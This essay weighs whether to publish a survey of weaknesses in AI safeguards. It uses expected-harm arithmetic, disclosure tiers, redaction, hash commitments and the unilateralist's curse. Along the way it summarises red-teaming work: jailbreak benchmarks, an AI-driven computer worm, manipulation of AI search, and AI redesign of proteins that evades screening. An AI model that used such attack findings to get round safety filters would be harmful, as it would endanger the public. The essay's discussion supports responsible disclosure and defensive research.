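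## How can the risk and benefit of one synthesis be compared?

Even an author with no commercial motive has to weigh what attackers would gain from her survey against what defenders would lose without it. The researcher and her colleague could start with six questions:

1. What does the text add to what readers already have?
2. Who could use the addition to do harm?
3. What else would those people need?
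4. How soon could they get an equivalent anyway?
5. What would defenders do with the text?
6. Can anybody fix the weaknesses it describes?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort because a clear answer to an early one may settle the matter. If the survey adds nothing that would help anyone do harm, the colleague can drop his objection without finding out who might read the survey.

The second and third questions should be considered together, because the survey most helps someone who can act on its ranking of tested weaknesses but could not have produced that ranking himself. It helps him less if he would also need a laboratory or rare materials.

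The fourth question is how easily others could get the same information if the survey weren't published. The answer may differ between parts of the survey. An AI tool might rebuild the categories in an afternoon, while the test results could take someone 100 working days to reproduce.

The first four questions cover everything an attacker could gain, so a worried colleague may well stop there. The last two are about whether anyone else gains. A company's engineers can use the survey if the company can repair a weakness within a month, but defenders gain much less if nobody can repair it, as with downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

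### When does publication favour defenders?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines this trade-off for scientific research. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside science would discover the result on their own. Publication helps defenders more when good defences are possible, and it helps attackers less when they would have had the knowledge anyway.

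Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the software company can usually send one patch to every customer. No patch can stop viewers from trusting a familiar face in a synthetic video that impersonates someone, which was one of the misuses of AI that worried them. They concluded that AI researchers cannot assume that disclosure favours defence, and should learn from a wider range of fields.

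Surveys of AI safeguards involve both kinds of case, since a weakness in a hosted model resembles a software flaw, while a weakness in an open-weight model is closer to the video example.

The framework counts only discovery outside the scientific community, so an author cannot excuse publication by saying that another research group would publish the same thing. This exclusion makes sense as a rule for a whole field, because if every author used that excuse, they might all publish something that each of them would rather keep private. But an estimate of the effect of one author's decision has to count everyone who might supply an equivalent, because if another group is about to publish, the author's silence protects people for only a few days.

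*[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a post from 2020, praised the framework but noted that it does not explicitly discuss global catastrophes. Its writer guessed that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to keep the paper respectable for a wide audience. An author cannot tell from the framework's list of factors how much weight to give a very small chance of a very large disaster.

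A reader of the post worried that such frameworks encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking about the threat. The writer replied that this framework seemed more likely to prompt thought, and that even box-ticking could be an improvement where people would otherwise hardly consider the risk.

Happe and Cito's review of papers on attack software provides a little evidence for the second reply. Of the papers that recognised dual use, 52% gave defenders at least generic advice, compared with 9% of the others. The figures for concrete countermeasures were 23% and 4%, but chance could explain that difference. Careful authors may also tend to do both, so recognising dual use may not have led them to give the advice.

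### A formula for added harm

The answers to the first four questions can go into a simple formula:

*added harm = attempts a year × rise in success probability × damage × years until readers would have an equivalent*

The survey's uplift is the rise in the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage is the loss from one successful attack. The result is an expected value, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

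*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three factors to estimate the yearly harm from attacks that people carry out with an AI model's help, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the model. The estimate is meant for comparing AI companies' danger thresholds, rather than for judging papers. The formula for a survey also needs the fourth factor, because a survey stops making a difference once its readers would have had an equivalent anyway.

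Three cases with invented numbers show how the formula works. In the first, people who would use the survey make two attempts a year. The survey raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.01, or one percentage point. A success does $1 billion of damage, and attackers would otherwise have had an equivalent after half a year:

2 × 0.01 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $10 million

In other words, publication creates about a 1% chance of one more billion-dollar attack.

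In the second case, attackers can use an AI tool to rebuild the survey in 0.02 years, or about a week. Nothing else changes, and the added harm falls to $0.4 million:

2 × 0.01 × $1 billion × 0.02 = $0.4 million

The third case is a possible catastrophe. Someone makes an attempt once every ten years, and the survey raises the chance of success by only 0.001, but a success does $1 trillion of damage:

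0.1 × 0.001 × $1 trillion × 0.5 = $50 million

Publication has a one in 20,000 chance of leading to this disaster, but the expected harm is five times as large as in the first case.

The formula assumes that publication changes only the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues also give a more general version, in which the number of attempts and the damage can change too. This matters for a survey that creates an attention hazard. Suppose that attackers in the first case would have succeeded 5% of the time without the survey and succeed 6% of the time with it, and that the publicity also inspires a third attempt each year:

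(3 × 0.06 − 2 × 0.05) × $1 billion × 0.5 = $40 million

One extra attempt a year has made the added harm four times as large.

### What defenders would have to gain

The researcher needs a matching estimate of the harm that defenders avert by having the survey sooner:

*harm averted = attempts a year × fall in success probability × damage × years gained by defenders*

The number of attempts may be higher here, because a repair also protects against attackers who have never heard of the survey. Suppose that attackers in the first case make ten attempts a year in total, and only two of these come from people who would use the survey. If the survey leads to repairs that lower every attempt's chance of success by 0.003, and defenders get it half a year sooner, they avert $15 million of harm:

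10 × 0.003 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $15 million

Publication then does $5 million more good than harm. Because the repairs affect five times as many attempts as the survey's malicious readers make, publication would break even if the repairs lowered the chance of success by 0.002, a fifth of the increase those readers get from the survey.

The next table assumes that defenders avert $15 million of harm in all three cases. The added harm is also the break-even point, the amount defenders would have to avert for publication to do as much good as harm.

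| Invented case | Added harm (break-even point) | Harm averted | Net effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, equivalent after half a year | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million gain |
| Same attack, attackers can rebuild the survey in a week | $0.4 million | $15 million | $14.6 million gain |
| Catastrophic attack, equivalent after half a year | $50 million | $15 million | $35 million loss |

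The large gain in the second case depends on the assumption that attackers would rebuild the survey in a week while defenders would take half a year, perhaps because nobody has told them to look. If defenders could also rebuild it in a week, having it sooner would avert only $0.6 million of harm, and the net benefit of publication would be $0.2 million. Good AI tools therefore make the decision less important, and they make the case for publication strong only if attackers would use them sooner than defenders would.

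If the one attempt every ten years is the only threat in the catastrophic case, the repairs would have to lower its chance of success by 0.001 to cancel the survey's help. That is very unlikely unless somebody can fix the weakness.

These calculations probably overstate the harm from weaknesses that developers repair quickly, because a repair also makes the survey less useful to attackers. A more careful estimate would use a lower uplift after the repair.

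### The inputs are guesses

Anterola and colleagues had much more evidence about cyberattacks than the researcher would have about her survey. They still describe all their inputs as illustrative and say their calculation does not determine whether a company should release a model.

The estimate used for yearly worldwide damage from cybercrime was $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, so using that figure instead would have made the starting number about thirty times smaller.

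Measured success rates can be just as uncertain. One AI model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

These errors multiply, so if each of the four inputs in the first case could be three times too high or too low, the added harm could be anywhere from about $0.12 million to $810 million.

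The method is still useful if every plausible set of inputs gives the same answer. Anterola and colleagues reached one fairly stable conclusion. In their model, giving the public access to an AI system that can complete a whole network intrusion would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, even when they used the low end of the cybercrime estimate. Their conclusion about giving access only to trusted users changed with the inputs.

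The researcher and her colleague could do the same by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest values either of them finds plausible. If the benefit of publishing exceeds the risk every time, they can stop arguing about the numbers. If the answer changes, they can see which input changed it and try to learn more about that input.

### Rare catastrophes dominate the sum

Suppose one survey could help with both the ordinary attack and the catastrophic one. The added harm is then $60 million, and five-sixths of it comes from an event with a probability of one in 20,000.

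Nobody can measure the uplift behind that figure. To show with 95% confidence that attackers succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, an experiment would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. The trial with laboratory novices had 153 participants. If the true rise in the third case were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the added harm would be $5 million, and the assumed benefit of $15 million would outweigh it.

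Conversely, someone could justify withholding almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Raising the damage figure from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, for example, raises the added harm to $5 billion. Judge Warren's argument about nuclear war in the *Progressive* case had this weakness.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, includes a questionnaire that asks staff at AI companies to suppose that a release led to a catastrophe and to describe what might have happened. If they can think of an at least somewhat plausible story, they should consider other ways to release the work. By the same reasoning, if the colleague cannot describe how someone would get from the survey to the disaster, he has little basis for putting the uplift at 0.001 or any other figure.

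Leaving the catastrophe out because it is hard to estimate would be a worse mistake, since that amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Navaie argues that averages are a poor guide when the worst outcomes are far worse than the typical one. He notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty, rather than judging safety by expected outcomes. An expected harm of $50 million represents a small chance of ruin for a great many people, though it sounds like the cost of a bad fire. The researcher should therefore report the probability and damage of the catastrophic case separately, because the total would hide them.

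### The value of waiting

Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can take information back once it is public, but an author who withholds it can still publish later. Waiting is therefore valuable if she expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose that the $10 million of added harm in the first case is an average of two possibilities. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is $4 million and a 20% chance that it is $34 million. If the researcher publishes today, the expected gain is $5 million. If she spends a month finding out which figure is right, she can publish only if it is the lower one. She will have used up one of the six months before an equivalent appears, so the expected gain is:

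0.8 × ($15 million − $4 million) × 5/6 = $7.3 million

In this example, waiting is better than publishing at once only if she gets the answer within about two and a half months. If she waits a month and learns nothing, the delay costs about $0.8 million.

Withholding a synthesis is also less reversible than it looks, because publishing it later cannot undo the damage from any attack that an earlier repair would have prevented.

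The survey may also leak. Wasil and colleagues consider a secret that each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping. If 100 people know it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. If 500 people know it, the chance is 92%. Wasil and colleagues give 60% for 100 people, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks it. A leak may be worse than publication, because it could reach attackers without reaching the engineers who could make repairs.

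### Authors as judges of their own work

A researcher who has spent four months on a survey may well overestimate its influence, but this alone need not change the decision. If she thinks the survey is twice as influential as it is, she will double both the benefit and the harm in the first case, and $30 million of benefit will still exceed $20 million of harm.

The bias matters when it affects one side more than the other. The researcher would like the credit for a published survey, so she may find it easier to imagine grateful engineers than successful attackers. The colleague may have the opposite bias, especially if people would blame him for an attack but not thank him for a repair.

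Some authors may also deliberately misreport how sensitive their work is. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that authors submitting to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, sort their claims by how sensitive the evidence is. It acknowledges that they might understate a claim's sensitivity, or overstate it to avoid releasing the evidence publicly.

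Wasil and colleagues warn that people may fill in a risk questionnaire to justify a decision they have already made. They recommend considering the risks as early as possible, before anyone writes a paper. The researcher has finished her draft, but she and her colleague could still write down their estimates separately before comparing them.

Many authors do not estimate the balance of risk and benefit at all. In Happe and Cito's review, 44% of the papers stated both harms and benefits, but only 7% documented how the authors had weighed them and reached a decision. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* gives its reasons for publication, one of which is that researchers and policymakers could not assess how serious the problem is without the paper's measurements. But it gives no figures for the harms and benefits of publishing, so readers cannot tell whether the decision was close.

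### Precaution or a presumption of openness?

If different plausible inputs give different answers, the researcher needs a default. She could follow a precautionary rule and withhold the survey unless she can show that it is very unlikely to contribute to serious harm, or follow a presumption of openness and publish it unless somebody can show a specific and serious danger.

The first argument for precaution is that she cannot undo publication. If she wrongly withholds the survey, defenders lose some time, but if she wrongly publishes it, people who had no say in the decision could die. Given Shevlane and Dafoe's warning, she also cannot assume that defenders will benefit more than attackers.

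The main difficulty is that withholding can also contribute to a disaster. Suppose the survey shows that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons has a serious gap. If the researcher stays silent and nobody repairs the filter, an attacker may find the gap himself. A rule against any action that might lead to catastrophe would then forbid both publishing and withholding, so she would still have to compare the two risks.

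A precautionary rule also needs an achievable standard of proof. Navaie cites the aircraft design target of less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but only as an analogy, because AI alignment lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes needed to make such a number meaningful. An author who had to prove her survey safe to a similar standard could never publish it.

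The case for openness depends partly on how common harmless surveys are. Suppose that 99 of every 100 surveys resemble the first case, with a net gain of $5 million each, and one resembles the third, with a net loss of $35 million. Publishing all 100 gains $460 million compared with withholding them all. A reviewer who stopped the dangerous survey would save $35 million, but each harmless survey stopped by mistake would cost $5 million, so the review would do more harm than good if it made more than seven such mistakes.

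This argument depends on how much harm the dangerous survey would do. If its expected net loss were $1 billion, publishing all 100 surveys would lose $505 million, and withholding them all would be better. The two policies break even when that survey's loss is $495 million. The argument also assumes that nobody can tell the surveys apart, but the six questions should usually help an author tell a general survey from a tested guide to catastrophic attacks.

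Another argument for openness is that the researcher may underestimate the benefit because she does not know most of the people who would gain from the synthesis. The colleague can fairly reply that the researcher may also underestimate the risk, since she does not know most of the attackers either.

Perhaps the best argument for openness is that people who want to restrict a result should have to produce the evidence. The colleague can describe a danger in steps that others can check for realism, while the researcher cannot show that no reader will ever misuse her survey. Navaie's proposed rules for AI safety research reflect this difference. People who want to restrict a result must say who could misuse it, how, and on what scale, and estimate how likely and serious the harm would be. They must also consider milder measures, specify the level of restriction, and set a date or condition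 for reviewing it. Leaving out any of these counts against the restriction.

Yet Navaie also wants a precautionary burden of proof for claims that an AI system is safe. These positions are compatible because they apply to different decisions. If a company wrongly claims that its system is safe, people who rely on it may be seriously harmed, and open research can help expose the mistake.

For most surveys of AI safeguards, the presumption of openness therefore seems the better default. It is weakest when a survey gives substantial new help with an attack that could kill very large numbers of people, and nobody could fix the vulnerability in time. The colleague should then still have to explain the danger, but the researcher should not demand proof beyond doubt before agreeing to wait.

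## What can be published in place of the full synthesis?

Even if the colleague convinces the researcher that her survey is dangerous, the danger probably lies in a few of its thirty pages. She can publish the rest now. She could reduce the few she holds back to totals, leave out their most usable details, wait until somebody has fixed the weaknesses, or show those pages only to people she has vetted. At the least, she could tell the public that she is withholding something.

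### Navaie's disclosure ladder

Navaie's proposed rules for AI safety research include a ladder with four levels:

- L0, public: authors release their code, data, tests and overall results, with a summary of what remains uncertain.
- L1, public with redactions: they release the same material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would help someone do harm, and they record their reasons.
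- L2, controlled access: vetted outsiders who want to replicate or attack the work receive the sensitive material under agreed terms.
- L3, delayed release: authors announce immediately that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists.

Suppose, as before, that the researcher has tested all two hundred weaknesses and found the ten that still work against one company's product. The table shows what her survey might contain at each level. At L2 and L3, the public would get the L1 version in the meantime.

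| Part of the survey | L0: public | L1: redacted | L2: controlled access | L3: delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of papers, categories, and the cause that four weaknesses share | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Severity ranking | Exact order | Three broad bands | Exact order for vetted readers | Exact order after repairs |
| Which ten weaknesses still work | Named | Only the number | Named for vetted readers | Named after repairs |
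| Prompts and code from the tests | Published | Removed | Vetted readers only | Published after repairs |
| Gaps that nobody defends | Described | Broad areas only | Described to vetted readers | Described once a defence exists |

The top row is the same at every level and contains most of what a newcomer, funder or regulator would want from the survey. The company that makes the product needs the test results whichever level she chooses, and she should send them before publishing anything.

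Material at L3 eventually reaches everyone, but material at L2 may never do so. A higher level is therefore not always more secretive. An author can also combine levels, for example by publishing a redacted paper and showing the missing parts to vetted readers.

Navaie uses the same ladder for dangerous information and for trade secrets, so a reader who learns only that some pages are at L2 cannot tell which of the two they contain. His scoring scheme gives full marks for transparency only to an author who lists what she has withheld, justifies it, explains how others can get access and sets a condition for reviewing the decision. Of these, the justification matters most to an outsider who suspects a commercial motive.

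### The Forum's tiers and the STREAM standard

AI companies have developed a scheme of their own for tests of what their models can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, sorts information into three tiers:

1. The public can learn the research question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations.
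2. Trusted networks of government agencies, researchers and other developers can also see detailed methods, a full description of the threat and a closer analysis of the results.
3. Specific vulnerabilities go only to people who need them to make a decision, such as the model's developer or a national security agency. Training data and private datasets also stay in this tier.

The first two tiers correspond roughly to Navaie's L1 and L2, but the defaults differ. Navaie expects authors to publish unless they can justify a restriction, whereas the Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. Few surveys of AI safeguards could meet the Forum's standard. That standard is easier to defend in biology, where the worst outcomes could kill a great many people.

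The Forum also has no public record of restrictions like Navaie's, so a company could follow the brief without telling anyone that it had put a finding in the third tier. One of the Forum's reasons for keeping training data private is commercial.

The Forum's tiers limit what companies reveal, while *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for what they should report about chemical and biological evaluations. It also includes examples of excellent reporting. McCaslin and colleagues proposed the standard because published reports often give outsiders too little information to judge an evaluation's quality.

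*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It notes that several developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

A checklist like STREAM also helps readers notice what a company has withheld. If every report has to address the same 28 points, readers can see which ones a company has skipped, whereas they may never notice the omission in a report without a fixed structure.

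### Publishing totals instead of details

MLCommons relied heavily on aggregate results when it released its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each of the eight systems and showed how much its safety declined under attack. For each kind of harm and each category of attack, they published only a figure pooled across all eight systems. They withheld the attack prompts and code, in keeping with their test of whether a release makes a weakness easier to exploit.

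An attacker therefore cannot look up which system is weakest against the harm he has in mind. Customers can still compare overall grades, and developers can see which kinds of harm need the most attention across the industry. But a pooled figure can hide a serious failure. If eight systems give unsafe answers 20% of the time on average, each might be at 20%, or one might be at 100% and the other seven below 9%.

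The protection is also limited here because all eight systems are open-weight. An attacker could download them and run his own tests, although he would first have to assemble the attacks.

Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. They expect to keep results on indiscriminate weapons pooled in future releases, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Results on child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts advised that figures for each system would help organisations that respond to this abuse. MLCommons now expects to publish those figures in later releases. The two subjects are similarly grave, but the decisions differed, partly because defenders would use the results differently.

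Some of MLCommons' reasons for withholding results are unrelated to attackers. Its automated judge still makes too many mistakes, and the benchmark had only 24 original requests for each kind of harm, so it could not give reliable margins of error for each system. MLCommons also feared that developers would train their models to pass the published prompts without making the models safer in general.

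Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the complete evidence under controlled conditions. The reviews so far include an MLCommons member organisation's check of the attack implementations, which is useful but less convincing than a check by someone with no connection to MLCommons.

### Leaving out the key item

Researchers can publish totals in place of sensitive measurements, but when the dangerous part of a paper is a method, they may have to remove it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported building a prototype of a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm uses AI to devise its attacks. The paper has a statement about dual use before its introduction.

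According to that statement, they withheld parts of their method, the AI agent's tools, and experimental details that readers did not need. Before removing a detail, they considered how much its absence would hinder other researchers' understanding of the threat. They also chose not to develop features that would have made the worm harder to detect, since they could show that the threat was real without them. This is safer than developing the features and redacting them, because redacted details can still leak.

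Before publication, Guan and colleagues asked their university for guidance and informed several Canadian government bodies. They plan to release their test environment so that other researchers can try defences in it. Their university is also setting up a process through which vetted researchers can request the worm's code. Until that process is running, outsiders will find it hard to reproduce the main result.

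Redaction could not have hidden the fact that such a worm is possible, and Bostrom warned that a general idea of this kind can be hazardous even without details. Guan and colleagues thought that society needed to know about the threat to prepare for it, and they could hardly have warned people without revealing it.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* published its measurements of how people manipulate AI search but withheld the tools for doing it. Its authors reported their findings and suggested defences to all ten platforms they studied, and six acknowledged the report. The authors may release more aggregate data after a review.

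They justified publication partly by arguing that companies already sell this kind of manipulation. Guan and colleagues could not make that argument about their method, since they presented the worm as the first of its kind. The two papers have good reason to withhold different things, because they differ in how available their methods would be without publication.

For the researcher, the obvious key item to leave out is still her own set of test results.

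### Waiting for a fix

Delaying publication protects people while attackers could exploit a weakness that defenders have not yet repaired. Those who can repair it receive the full synthesis immediately, and everyone else receives it later.

In late 2023, scientists at Microsoft began to study whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. They found that the tools could. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the scientists worked confidentially for ten months with those companies and other organisations to improve the screening. They published their paper in *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use.

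This worked because a fairly small number of organisations could make the repair and were willing to. Other repairs may take much longer. Anthropic uses its AI models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. The share of real vulnerabilities that maintainers eventually repair should be higher, because some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms. Still, an author who promised to publish only after a repair could wait years.

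The Frontier Model Forum deals with this by allowing companies to share a vulnerability more widely once it is fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months. A time limit stops a company from burying a finding by never fixing the problem, but it could also lead to the publication of an attack that still works. For an open-weight model, a fix may never come. The researcher should therefore set a date to reconsider publication, without promising to publish then regardless of what has happened.

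A delay can also hurt defenders who haven't been told about the weaknesses. If she reports the ten weaknesses to one company, other companies with the same weaknesses remain exposed until the survey comes out. She could reduce this problem by warning every developer of a similar product, but then more people would know the secret.

### Managed access

Even after the DNA companies had improved their screening, Microsoft's scientists did not publish all of their data and code. Anyone who wants the sensitive material has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which handles requests as follows:

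1. The applicant gives their identity, their affiliation and the intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement, including a promise not to disclose the material.
4. The applicant then receives data or code from the approved tier. The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

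The scheme also includes rules for declassifying material once the risk falls, and for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently. The editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access.

Unlike sharing a file among trusted friends, the IBBIS scheme gives an unknown scientist with a good reason a way to get the material. But Microsoft's account does not report how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many IBBIS refused, so it is hard to judge how well the scheme serves defenders. A slow committee would be little use to defenders during an attack. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* raised the same objection about pathogen data.

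Elsewhere, managed access is still largely a plan. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which recommends basing access to each tool on its level of risk. It adds that managed access makes it possible to oversee how people use the tools. A month later, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation still had to define the risk tiers and build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

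An independent researcher has no endowment or committee, but she could ask an existing organisation to hold the restricted parts of her survey. Managed access works better for software than for a survey, because a custodian can keep a program on its own computer and let people send in questions. Anyone who reads the restricted parts of a survey can remember which weakness it ranked first and tell others.

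Having fewer readers therefore makes a leak much less likely. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who know the secret from 100 to 20 would lower the chance of a leak from 39% to about 10%.

### Announcing that something is missing

Whichever of these forms an author chooses, they can tell the public that they have withheld something. In Navaie's scheme, once a committee approves a restriction, a public log records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. Defenders then know that the material exists, so they can ask for access or challenge the restriction. If companies kept such logs, funders would also make fewer mistakes, because when they found no published safety papers on a subject, they could tell whether the companies had done the work privately.

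A notice that is too specific can create an attention hazard. An attacker who reads "we have withheld a way around the biology filter of a certain product" learns where to search, but would learn much less from "we have withheld some test results." Even with the vaguer notice, readers have to trust that the results exist and that the author will not quietly change them later.

A *cryptographic hash*, a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a text, reduces the need for that trust. The same text always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, under the widely used hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

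The researcher could use one as follows:

1. She writes the finding in a file, adds a long random number and calculates the file's hash.
2. She publishes only the hash, in a place where others can verify the date.
3. Once the company has repaired the weakness, she publishes the whole file.
4. Anyone can calculate the file's hash and check that it matches the one she published earlier.

The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. Suppose her file said only "the most severe weakness is number 37", and an attacker knew how she would phrase the sentence. He could hash the sentence with each of the two hundred possible numbers and see which one matched. With a long enough random number in the file, he would have far too many possibilities to try.

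A matching hash proves that the researcher had this exact text when she published the hash, but it does not prove that the finding is true. She could cheat by publishing hashes of ten contradictory findings and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. Readers can detect this if she has to keep all her hashes on one public list and account for each one.

At least one AI company has used hashes in this way. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to undisclosed details of vulnerabilities its new model had found. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, and the company promised to release the details once patches existed.

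By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities had 7,349 entries. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the vulnerability, and the name of the affected software when the confidential repair period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list and is marked as withdrawn, which makes it harder to hide mistakes.

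The dates are less reliable than the hashes because Anthropic takes them from its own records and acknowledges that a date may be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants firm evidence of a date needs a copy of the ledger that somebody saved at the time. The ledger covers flaws in other people's software, and there seems to be no public example of an AI company doing the same for a withheld survey or for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

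A hash mainly helps an author who might otherwise rush to publish for fear of losing the credit, and it gives defenders nothing they can use to protect a product. It could also help outside investigators whose report a company wants to edit. If they publish a hash of their original draft, they can later prove what it contained, provided they are free to reveal the draft.

### When readers can fill in the gaps

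All of these forms except full managed access make something public, and readers may be able to work out the withheld part from it. The simplest way is subtraction. Suppose an evaluator tests eight systems on the same number of requests and reports that they gave unsafe answers 20% of the time on average, but withholds the separate figures. The eight percentages must add up to 160. If seven of the developers publish their own results from the test, and these add up to 70, the eighth system must have given unsafe answers 90% of the time.

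The evaluator can also give the figure away in a later release. Suppose a ninth system joins the test, the other eight results stay the same, and the average rises from 20% to 25%. The results now add up to 225 instead of 160, so the new system is at 65%. In the hospital example, two harmless totals revealed in the same way that Ann had diabetes. Before publishing a new total, an evaluator has to compare it with every total already published, including those from other organisations.

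Leaving out a detail can also reveal information. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that reports normally name the models tested, but not when the results show a vulnerability in a particular model that could significantly increase biological risks. If a company usually names its models and then publishes a report that does not, readers may conclude that the unnamed model has a serious weakness, and they may be able to identify it from the report's date. The NSA avoided this problem in *Halkin* by refusing to say whether it had acquired anyone's messages, whether or not it had. A company could similarly never name models in a certain kind of report, but readers would then also lose the names that are harmless to publish.

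If the researcher deletes the ranking from her survey but spends four pages on one weakness and a paragraph on each of the others, readers can guess which one worried her most. And if she deletes the sentence saying that four weaknesses share a cause but still discusses them side by side, a reader with an AI tool and the two hundred papers may soon find the connection.

Before publishing a redacted draft, a researcher can test whether the missing material is easy to reconstruct. She could give the draft to someone who has not seen the original, along with the public papers and a good AI tool, and ask them to fill in what was removed. If they succeed in an afternoon, she can either remove more or restore the passage, since the redaction would delay honest readers by an afternoon and provide hardly any protection. If they fail after a week, the redaction is probably worth something, although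 an attacker may keep trying for longer.

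## Who should decide, and how can the decision be challenged?

Someone has to judge whether a redaction that holds up for a week is good enough. The researcher knows the survey best, but she wants credit for publishing it, and her colleague wants to avoid blame for an attack. Even if neither were biased, letting every author decide alone would still be risky.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 research groups hold the same dangerous material. They all want what is best for the public, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group releases the material is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the other groups cannot undo the release.

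*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the term *unilateralist's curse* for the problem that one group's mistake is enough to release what every other group has withheld. If *N* groups each independently make that mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The problem resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. One of the paper's examples is the *Progressive* case, in which several governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and had kept it secret, but one magazine published it.

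One remedy is for the researcher to discuss the decision with everyone else who could write the same survey, but she may not know who they are, and the discussion could itself spread the dangerous information. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two others. She can imagine that she is the most optimistic of all the people who could publish, and ask whether she would still go ahead. In one version of their model, if four people could publish, each should do so only if the estimated benefit is at least about as large as a typical error in the estimate. Alternatively, she can accept a majority vote even if she disagrees with it, or act on her prediction of the result if no vote is possible.

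A vote also needs to include people who considered writing such a survey and decided it was too dangerous, not only those who wrote one.

The unilateralist's curse applies less neatly to a survey of public papers than to a secret result. When 20 groups share a secret and none has published it, their silence suggests that most of them think it is dangerous. If nobody has published a survey like the researcher's, that is most likely because nobody has found the time to write one. If 19 other groups do have equivalent surveys and the same 5% error rate, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will publish even if she doesn't.

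### When one objection is enough

Letting any one reviewer who sees a danger stop publication would block more harmless work than a majority vote would. Suppose five people review a useful and harmless survey, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to it. If one objection is enough to block the survey, the chance of it being blocked is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Under a majority vote, at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

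Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the same problem in reverse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. So neither the researcher's own confidence nor one colleague's worry should be enough to decide whether she publishes the survey.

These calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, which is rarely true of researchers who read the same papers and use the same AI tools. If the 20 groups always made the same mistake together, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5% instead of 64%. If half of each group's 5% error rate came from a misunderstanding that all 20 share, and the rest were independent, the chance would be about 42%.

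Shared mistakes weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make voting less useful. If every reviewer has the same misunderstanding and it makes release look safe, even a rule requiring a unanimous vote would not stop the release. A reviewer from another field may therefore add more protection than three more reviewers with the researcher's training.

Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether discouraging unilateral action would have done more good than harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession. However, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential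 that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

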